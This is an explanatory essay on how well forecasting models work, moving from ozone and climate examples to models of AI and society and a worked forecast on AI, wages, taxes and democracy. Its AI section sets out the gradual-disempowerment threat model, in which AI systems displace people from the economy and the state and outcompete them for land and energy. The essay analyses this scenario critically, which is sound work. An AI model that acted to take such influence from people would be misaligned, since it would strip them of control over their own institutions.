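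A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Production of CFCs almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists modelled what would have happened without the treaty if production had grown by 3 percent a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. The warning was one of several causes of the treaty, since the hole itself alarmed governments and chemical companies were able to develop substitutes.

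### Scoring a warning that people heeded

If a disaster doesn't happen after a warning, the warning may have worked or it may have been wrong. Suppose the warning seems equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong. If it is right, the disaster has an 80 percent chance of happening without action and a 5 percent chance with it. If it is wrong, the chance is zero either way.

| What people did | Chance that the warning was right, if no disaster follows |
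|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 / (0.20 + 1) = 17% |
| Acted | 0.95 / (0.95 + 1) = 49% |

If people ignore a warning and the predicted harm doesn't happen, that is good evidence the warning was wrong, but if they act on it, the outcome is almost no evidence either way. Forecasters whose warnings people heed can therefore end up with a better or worse reputation than they deserve.

For ozone, researchers could test the links that the treaty did not change. In 1987 they flew aircraft into the Antarctic hole and found high levels of a chlorine compound where ozone was low, as the theory predicted. They can also rerun an old model with actual emissions, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections for forcing.

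Replacing a model's inputs with real data works less well for a coupled model of society, because such a model calculates human behaviour internally and may have no separate input to replace. Overriding its investment or birth rates with observed ones switches off some of the feedback loops that produced the forecast.

Spain's epidemic shows the same difficulty over a few weeks. Using data up to 29 March, Castro and colleagues' model gave only a 26 percent chance that the existing restrictions would bring cases to a peak. The government closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The researchers think the closure may have played an important part. Because the 26 percent figure assumed the old restrictions, the peak neither confirms nor refutes it.

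### Why couple domains at all?

Despite these problems, modeling one domain at a time can cause larger errors than roughly estimating how the domains are connected. A single-domain model has to assume that everything outside it stays fixed or follows a set path.

The climate feedbacks provide an example. In one set of models that Roe and Baker cite, f was 0.42 for water vapour and related changes in the atmosphere, 0.17 for clouds and 0.11 for melting ice and snow. Someone who calculated the extra warming from each feedback alone and added the results to the basic 1.2 °C would get about 2.5 °C. Acting together, the three have an f of 0.70, which gives 4.0 °C:

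1.2 / (1 − 0.70) = 4.0

The missing 1.5 °C comes from the interactions. Water vapour warms the air, the warmth melts ice, and the darker surface causes more warming, which adds more water vapour. The three separate studies would leave out this extra warming, however carefully each was done.

Coupling also affects the margin of error. If population and income per person are each uncertain by 20 percent, total output is uncertain by about 28 percent when the two errors are unrelated, about 40 percent when they always go in the same direction, and almost nothing when they always cancel. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* therefore uses projections that treat population, output and emissions as dependent on one another. The US government's earlier estimates used five fixed scenarios, which critics said did not cover the real uncertainty.

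A coupled model can also show, without forecasting any dates, that a remedy in one domain has side effects in another. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In a model of the ozone layer alone, the switch would look like a complete success. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced causes nearly eight times as much warming as HFC-134a, so the switch still helped the climate. But the remaining problem was large enough that governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too.

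Coupling widens the range of results. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) used a model to trace radioactive waste as it leaked from a store into a protective buffer, then into rock and then into drinking water. The number of uncertain settings that mattered rose from one to two, then five, then six. The results became more uncertain at every stage, most of all when the waste reached the rock. Puy and colleagues suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive, which would make the rule easier to check, although the dose is what harms people.

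A small model can look precise because it leaves out a process that matters, so a larger model's wider range does not mean it is less accurate. Puy and colleagues give the example of two popular equations for the water that crops lose to the air, whose results can differ by a factor of two. Using only one of them makes the result look more certain without adding any knowledge. Puy and colleagues recommend checking after each addition whether the extra detail still helps answer the question, and they accept complex models for exploring what a set of assumptions implies.

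### Planning without a single forecast

Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called this second use *exploratory modelling* in 1993. The modeller runs many plausible versions of the model and looks for plans that work acceptably in most of them, instead of finding the best settings and making one forecast. The method is meant for *deep uncertainty*, in which experts can't agree on the right model or the probabilities.

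As a small example using sets A and B, suppose the stock is a town's population in thousands, and the council must provide water for year 100. Supplying a thousand people costs 1 unit, and each thousand left without water costs 3. The council can also build the small system with room to expand, which costs 50 extra now and 1.2 per thousand people added later. *Regret* is a plan's cost minus that of the best plan for the same future.

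| Plan | Cost if population is 376 | Cost if population is 674 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for 376 | 376 | 1,270 | 596 |
| Build for 674 | 674 | 674 | 298 |
| Build for 376, expand if needed | 426 | 784 | 110 |

The third plan always costs a little more than the cheapest one, but the council can choose it without deciding which forecast is right. The plan depends on expanding in time. The two populations differ by 35 percent by year 80, which would leave about twenty years to build.

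*New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* makes a similar case for climate research, warning that overconfident projections could lead governments to build flood defences that prove unnecessary or inadequate. It suggests varying the physics in climate models widely to map the range of possible outcomes without claiming precise probabilities, even though this may increase the stated uncertainty at first.

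The number of runs that reach an outcome is a poor guide to that outcome's probability. Sherwood and Forest warn against reading the spread of climate models as a probability distribution, because the models share conceptual errors. The same warning applies to a million runs of World3 with one set of equations, since every run shares any errors in those equations. A plan that works in every run may still fail in conditions the modeller didn't include. In the example, the council considered two sizes of growing town but no future in which the population peaks and then falls.

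## Models of AI and society, and their first results

Experts are deeply uncertain whether AI will take economic and political power away from most people. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, and even more about what better AI would do to jobs, elections and governments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, that need disappears.

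Competition would push firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People who expect AI to take over an occupation would also stop training for it, which would make automation even more attractive.

A government has to avoid angering its police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. The government would also depend less on ordinary people's taxes, as oil states already do.

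Culture could change in a similar way if AI produced most of what people read and watched, and acted as their adviser and companion. Even the most harmful ideologies have so far needed enough living followers to sustain them. AI systems that spread and maintained an ideology would remove that need.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't secure basics such as land and energy, because AI systems outcompete them for these resources. Relative disempowerment can occur while the economy grows fast and incomes rise, so the usual economic statistics cannot rule it out.

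### Reinforcing links of unknown strength

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these systems will correct one another. First, one system's influence on another can work against people as easily as for them, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Second, relying on one system to correct another can overload the first. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with benefits, people would depend on it for their living and lose more if it stopped serving them. Third, the same incentives to replace people operate in all three systems.

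This claim is about feedback loops, so the formula for loop strength applies, at least roughly. Suppose AI directly removes 10 percent of people's influence, however one measures it. The total loss is 20 percent if the loop strength is 0.5, and 50 percent if it is 0.8. At 1 or above, the loss keeps growing. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that reinforcing loops exist, but they do not estimate how strong the loops are, and only strong loops would make the loss effectively irreversible.

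Other loops work in the opposite direction. For example, voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes or restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to fight such policies, which would weaken this loop but might not cancel it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume, often without saying so, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. In a fully coupled model, mass unemployment, unrest or new laws could slow investment in AI. Leaving out that possibility treats AI progress the way DICE treats technology, as something that keeps improving whatever happens to the climate.

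Nobody can calculate any of this from the prose argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of that argument into a flowchart, in which wide use of AI displaces workers until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. The flowchart has no rates or delays, so it can't be used to predict when this would happen.

### How GATE turns computing power into growth

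The research group Epoch AI has built a quantitative model, but it covers only the economy. *GATE* (2025) describes it as an integrated assessment model, like DICE. In the model, investment pays for computing power, which lets AI take over tasks. This automation raises output, which funds more investment.

GATE's forerunner is a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. In Davidson's model, training with more computing power lets AI do harder tasks, and AI that can help with research then speeds up its own improvement. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do about a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. GATE uses Davidson's *FLOP gap*, the distance between the computing power at which automation takes off and the computing power at which it is complete.

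GATE measures computing power as *effective compute*, which also counts improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = computing hardware × software efficiency

Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. The economist Ben Golub praises this distinction as realistic in Golub's *GATE review*. Between the two ends of the FLOP gap, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with each tenfold increase in effective compute:

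share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (tenfold increases so far / tenfold increases needed)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, that automation takes off at 10³⁰ computing operations, and that it is complete at 10³⁵. A system trained with 10³² operations is two fifths of the way between these thresholds on a logarithmic scale, so it can do 46 percent of tasks. If the thresholds were instead 10³² and 10³⁷, the same system could still do only 10 percent. Both versions predict exactly the same history until training reaches 10³⁰ operations, so data from before that point cannot distinguish them. GATE's modellers know about this problem, and an optional add-on makes investors uncertain between several automation curves that are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off.

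The next step converts automation into output:

output = technology × (effective labour)^a × (capital)^b × (land)^c

The exponents add up to 1. Effective labour combines all tasks, whether people or "digital workers" do them, and tasks that remain slow hold back the rest. A setting called ρ controls the strength of these bottlenecks, which get worse as ρ falls further below zero. If digital workers are unlimited and people move to the tasks that AI can't do, the highest possible effective labour, compared with no automation, is:

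(1 − share automated)^(1/ρ − 1)

The table applies this to GATE's default of −0.65, to the same setting with displaced workers staying idle, and to a much stronger bottleneck.

| Share of tasks automated | Default, workers move | Default, workers stay idle | ρ = −3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 22 |

Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, were surprised to find that growth may exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated (*AI and explosive growth redux*). With an illustrative exponent of 0.6 for labour, automating 30 percent of tasks could raise output by about 72 percent without any new capital. Spread over three years, that is 20 percent a year, which helps explain the result.

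### GATE's first misses

With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, compared with around 3 percent a year recently. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were just as incredulous.

One GATE result can already be checked. The model put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the announced budget of OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. Actual investment was far lower. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, such as firms capturing only a small part of AI's benefits, but say they don't fully understand the gap. When they added that effect and investor uncertainty to the model, its initial investment fell only from 24 to 15 percent of world output.

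They also combined these two changes with the assumption that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was then 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and it still became explosive (above 30 percent a year) around full automation. That the result holds under these changes gives it some support, but every version has the same basic structure, as in the million runs of World3. That structure omits other bottlenecks, such as the slow spread of new technology and a shortage of training data. It also omits productivity gains from AI research unrelated to computing, which would raise growth.

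Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are conditional and are not its forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. That is a reasonable disclaimer for a tool that lets users change the settings. But Potlogea and Ho also use the model to argue that the world may be investing too little in AI, and that confident scepticism about explosive growth is hard to justify. The argument against scepticism needs only a plausible mechanism, but the one about investment depends on the part of the model that has already failed badly.

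Other economists get very different results. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of AI's effect on growth from 0.25 percent (the low end of an OECD study) to 30 percent (GATE). This range is so wide that the choice of model matters far more than the settings within any one model.

GATE also can't represent a loss of human influence, because a benevolent planner makes every decision, aiming to maximize one typical household's consumption over time. Even if machines did all the work, the household would still receive the output. Gradual disempowerment is therefore impossible in GATE under any settings, much as a collapse is nearly impossible in DICE.

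### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a scenario, but they also say that their goal is "predictive accuracy", and the story gives dates for many of its claims, so it is fair to score it as a forecast.

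The forecasters derived part of the timeline behind it by extrapolating *time horizons*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates an AI's time horizon as how long a person would need for the hardest software tasks the AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons until AI could complete tasks long enough for it to replace the best human programmers. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. The table compares that assumption with steady doubling, where the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

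| Months from start | Growth with steady doubling | Growth with ever faster doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| 24 | 16 times | 29 times |
| 36 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 48 | 256 times | About 40,000 times |
| 60 | 1,024 times | Infinite |

The doubling times in the last column never add up to more than 6 / 0.1, or 60 months, however many doublings there are. The doomsday equation predicted an infinite population for the same reason. The two curves are too close to tell apart with noisy data after one year, but they are far apart after five.

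In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long criticism of the model. titotal pointed out that the starting point hardly matters with the faster curve, because a time horizon that starts at one second reaches infinity on the same date as one that starts at one hour. titotal also argued that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted earlier data poorly. The forecasters defended the curve by arguing that it should bend upwards eventually, since an AI that can work alone for a month may need few new skills to work for a year. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how sharply the curve should bend or when.

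The forecasters corrected some of the errors and replaced the model in December 2025. They had also added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely year when they published it, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year if most of the remaining probability lies in later years, but the title gives only the most likely year.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with them and expected slower progress, reports that their dates moved later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. Revisions in both directions are less worrying than repeated revisions in one direction, such as the UN's recent ones for peak population. The changes in both directions also show how strongly a few months of news can affect such a forecast.

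### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened. They found that measurable progress over nine months had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

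The result depends on the averaging method. The forecasters' preferred methods, which group similar predictions together, gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. To their credit, the forecasters explained why they trusted the lower figures more, even though the higher ones would have made their forecasts look better. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* publishes the evidence for and against each prediction, so outsiders can check many of these judgements.

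Three quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a forecast that many readers thought absurd. But the early part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends, and its most unusual claims concern what happens after AI automates research. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at 65 percent of the original pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Grading the predictions for 2025 cannot test whether such a leap will happen.

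### Forecasters expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

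| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated the four results, and the superforecasters were further off. The same technology drove all four, so they are weak evidence about who forecasts best in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times, so neither group was simply cautious about technology.

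Individual forecasters were no more accurate overall than a forecast of no change or an extension of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well. On the AI questions, predicting no change would have failed completely.

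Forecasts of AI progress over shorter periods have missed by less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about the coming year were close on most tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and again found that superforecasters and the public expected too little, while experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. They have a commercial reason to promise fast progress, so their forecasts may have been close partly because progress happened to be fast.

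### A panel that keeps revising

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven prize problems in mathematics. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The median expert had rightly thought such a result more likely than not, but it came about fourteen years before the deadline.

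The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. When the survey began, the longest time horizon of any AI model at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

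The forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. But *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to nearly eight hours by the end of the year. Even the original seven-month trend would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the same experts gave 2030 as their median date, perhaps because they expected progress to slow.

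Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panel members also raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040. Superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as experts did. The median expert still gave 2050 as the date by which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, if that happened this century. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks.

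LEAP's wording has caused trouble too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a question that offered only three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and no way to reject all of them. Readers also found that the institute's first report had presented the answers as probabilities, when the question asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. The two can differ widely: if everyone is 70 percent sure of a scenario, the share who end up choosing it could still be close to 0 or 100 percent. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting the error.

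### When the trend itself speeds up

Forecasters who extrapolated trends in AI did better than most, but these trends can break, as population trends did. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

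A forecaster who extended the old line would have been badly wrong within months, despite having four years of steady data. The new slope is less certain than the old one because it is based on only a few of the 13 models.

The cause of the steep slope is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. If so, the steep slope should end once that backlog is used up. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope could continue or become steeper. Both explanations fit the data so far, and data from 2027 should help to distinguish them.

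Other measures show smaller changes at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, looks at an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of progress on this index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. To someone who follows only the best model at each moment, these might look like two accelerations across the whole field, although each company sped up only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering.

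Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). This difference might explain why two general capability indices show no break like the one in loss.

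*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines whether the loop is now strong enough to accelerate progress without more computing power. Davidson, who also wrote the 2023 model, divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit the second.

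The strengths of the steps multiply. If each of the three steps passes on 1.1 times the gain it receives, a 10 percent gain grows to about 13 percent after one full round (10 × 1.1³), and progress accelerates. If each step passes on only 0.9 times the gain, it shrinks to about 7 percent (10 × 0.9³), and the acceleration fades. These three numbers are hard to measure, and a small error in each is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a temporary boost.

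### From what AI can do to who holds power

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions and have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots, models that reason in notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed.

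This is one forecaster's record, but the difference has a plausible cause. Companies test new models within days, on scales with past results, so forecasters of capability can extrapolate a trend and soon learn whether they were right. Political influence has no agreed scale, and nobody will announce the day voters lose it. Tetlock's experts had clearer events to forecast, such as whether a country would declare a nuclear weapon.

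A good record of forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to long-range risks. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-range risks. Short-range accuracy is therefore no guide to whose views of those risks to trust, and those views differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts, who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent. Gradual disempowerment might not count as either outcome until very late.

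The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030, and one is about labour force participation in rich countries. It is more relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than any test of mathematics, but participation is still an indirect measure. It can fall because people study longer or retire earlier, and it can stay high while wages and bargaining power decline.

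## A worked forecast: AI, wages and political influence

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has no quantities or dates, so events can't refute it as it stands. But part of it can be turned into a forecast: as income from AI replaces wages, states will depend less on their citizens, who will lose political influence. This forecast consists of four linked claims.

1. AI does more of the work that people are now paid to do.
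2. Workers' share of total income falls.
3. Governments raise less tax from wages and more from capital, including AI companies.
4. Governments respond less to what citizens want.

The chain can break at any point. For example, workers might lose income while governments keep taxing them as heavily as before. Each link therefore needs its own measure and naive baseline.

### How much paid work AI does

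Official statistics mostly count the firms that use AI rather than measure how much work it does. The US Census Bureau's regular survey, for example, counts a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails the same as one that has replaced half its clerks with AI. In that survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025.

Two years of data also support very different forecasts. A straight line through those figures gives about 27 percent of firms by the end of 2030, while growth at a constant percentage rate would reach every firm in the country by early 2030.

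Computing capacity is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 capacity served users, and the rest went to research and training. But these figures don't separate business tasks, such as processing invoices, from personal ones, such as writing birthday poems.

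A better measure would be a yearly survey of the share of 2025's paid tasks that AI now does, with each task weighted by the wages paid for it. If AI takes over half the tasks of clerks who earn a tenth of all wages, and no one else's, the share is 5 percent. The survey would have to start soon to be useful by 2030. Trend extrapolation suits this link best, since it did at least as well as expert judgement on AI capabilities, but forecasters would need to redo it every year because adoption eventually levels off.

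### Labour's share of income

Wages have a much longer record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has calculated labour's share every quarter since 1947, by dividing what workers in nonfarm businesses receive by the value of what those businesses produce. The share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

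Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline in the labor share to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000, which implies an average fall of about 0.42 percentage points a year since then. The latest fall is faster, as FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the share 1.8 percent (about one percentage point) lower in the second quarter than a year earlier.

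| Baseline for the US labour share | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Average pace since 2000 | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Pace of the past year | 48.4% | 43.6% |

The average pace of decline in workers' share of national income since 2000 is the fairest baseline, though the decline has been uneven. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. A one-year fall that ends within that range or just below it is weak evidence of a new trend.

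The fall in workers' share of income is even weaker as evidence about AI. Most of it happened before AI could do much paid work, and the economist Gregory Daco says that even recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If the share keeps falling at its old pace, the forecast will look right for reasons unrelated to AI. To be evidence of AI's effect, the fall would have to speed up and be steepest in the industries where AI does the most work.

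The forecast must also specify which release of the data counts. Indeed's Hiring Lab gave the share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent, but later reports give 53.7 percent. The difference, apparently a revision, is as large as a typical year's decline.

The measure could also mislead because output includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and AI chips become obsolete within a few years. Heavy spending on data centres could therefore lower labour's share without making their owners richer. A second version of the measure that excludes this cost would show whether that was happening.

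### Who pays the taxes

The table uses averages from *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), published by the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The second column adds up personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes, which come mostly from wages.

| Year | Taxes mostly on wages (% of GDP) | Corporate income tax (% of GDP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
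| 1990 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 2000 | 17.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 2010 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The ratio rose to 6.0 when the financial crisis cut company profits, but by 2023 it was back at its 2007 level. The OECD calls the mix of taxes "remarkably stable", so "no change" is a sensible baseline. The United States depends on wages more than most OECD members do. In 2023 it raised 40 percent of its tax revenue from personal income tax, 23.5 percent from social contributions and only 8.6 percent from corporate income tax.

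The newest figures go against the claim. The OECD (2025) reports that social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries in 2024, and that governments raised effective tax rates on labour. The OECD (2026) reports that the tax burden on a single worker with average pay rose in 24 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025.

But we would also expect higher taxes on workers if wages were shrinking and governments still needed the money. If labour's share fell from 53 to 48 percent of income, a government would have to raise its tax rate on wages by about a tenth to collect the same revenue. It would then depend on workers as much as before, even as they became poorer. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes labour income as the main source of funds for social protection in most countries, and as under pressure from both ageing and technology. Ageing alone might push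 governments towards other taxes, so this part of the forecast could come true without AI.

Corporate taxes rose from 12.3 percent of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, on average across 135 countries and territories, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*. As with wages, the change began long before the current AI boom.

The ratio in the table is flawed because it counts all personal income tax as tax on wages, including what an AI company's shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. For the United States, forecasters could instead use the income tax that employers withhold from pay, which the Treasury reports separately.

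### Do states that live on oil listen less?

The step from taxes to political influence is the weakest in this forecast. It relies on the theory that rulers who need taxes have to bargain with the people who pay them. Oil states offer a historical test, because oil can bring a government a large income that very few workers produce.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. It related these scores to exports of oil and other fuels five years earlier, adjusting for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's previous score. A one-standard-deviation increase in fuel exports as a share of GDP was associated with a score 0.49 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the score was 1.5 points lower. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many people and bring the state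 little money, had no such effect.

Oil states may differ from others in ways that these adjustments miss. One check is *fixed effects*, a method that essentially compares each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this weakness in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800 and fixed effects throughout. They found that more oil did not make countries less democratic, and in their main model it made them slightly more so. They also examined 53 oil- or mineral-reliant countries individually. Only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose.

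Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The effect remained in models with fixed effects.

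They also found that the study of 53 countries was flawed because it had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. A researcher who looked only at the oil states would miss this difference.

Andersen and Ross have the better argument, because oil money can't free a government from relying on taxpayers until the government receives it. But they chose the year of the break after seeing the data, and the size of the effect depends on that year. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. The period after 1980 was also dominated by a single worldwide wave of new democracies, so the countries are far from independent cases.

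### How far the comparison carries

Most of this evidence is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a later review, concludes that oil's most reliable effect is to keep autocracies from becoming democratic, and that studies of existing democracies have conflicting results.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. In the long run, democracy suffered in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that the oil boom in Guyana has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, although production began only in 2019.

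Norway, the obvious example of a rich oil democracy, gets 29 percent of its tax revenue from corporate taxes, the second-highest share in the OECD. But it still raises 45 percent from personal income tax and social contributions, so it has never stopped depending on its workers for revenue. No long-established democracy has, so the effects have not been observed.

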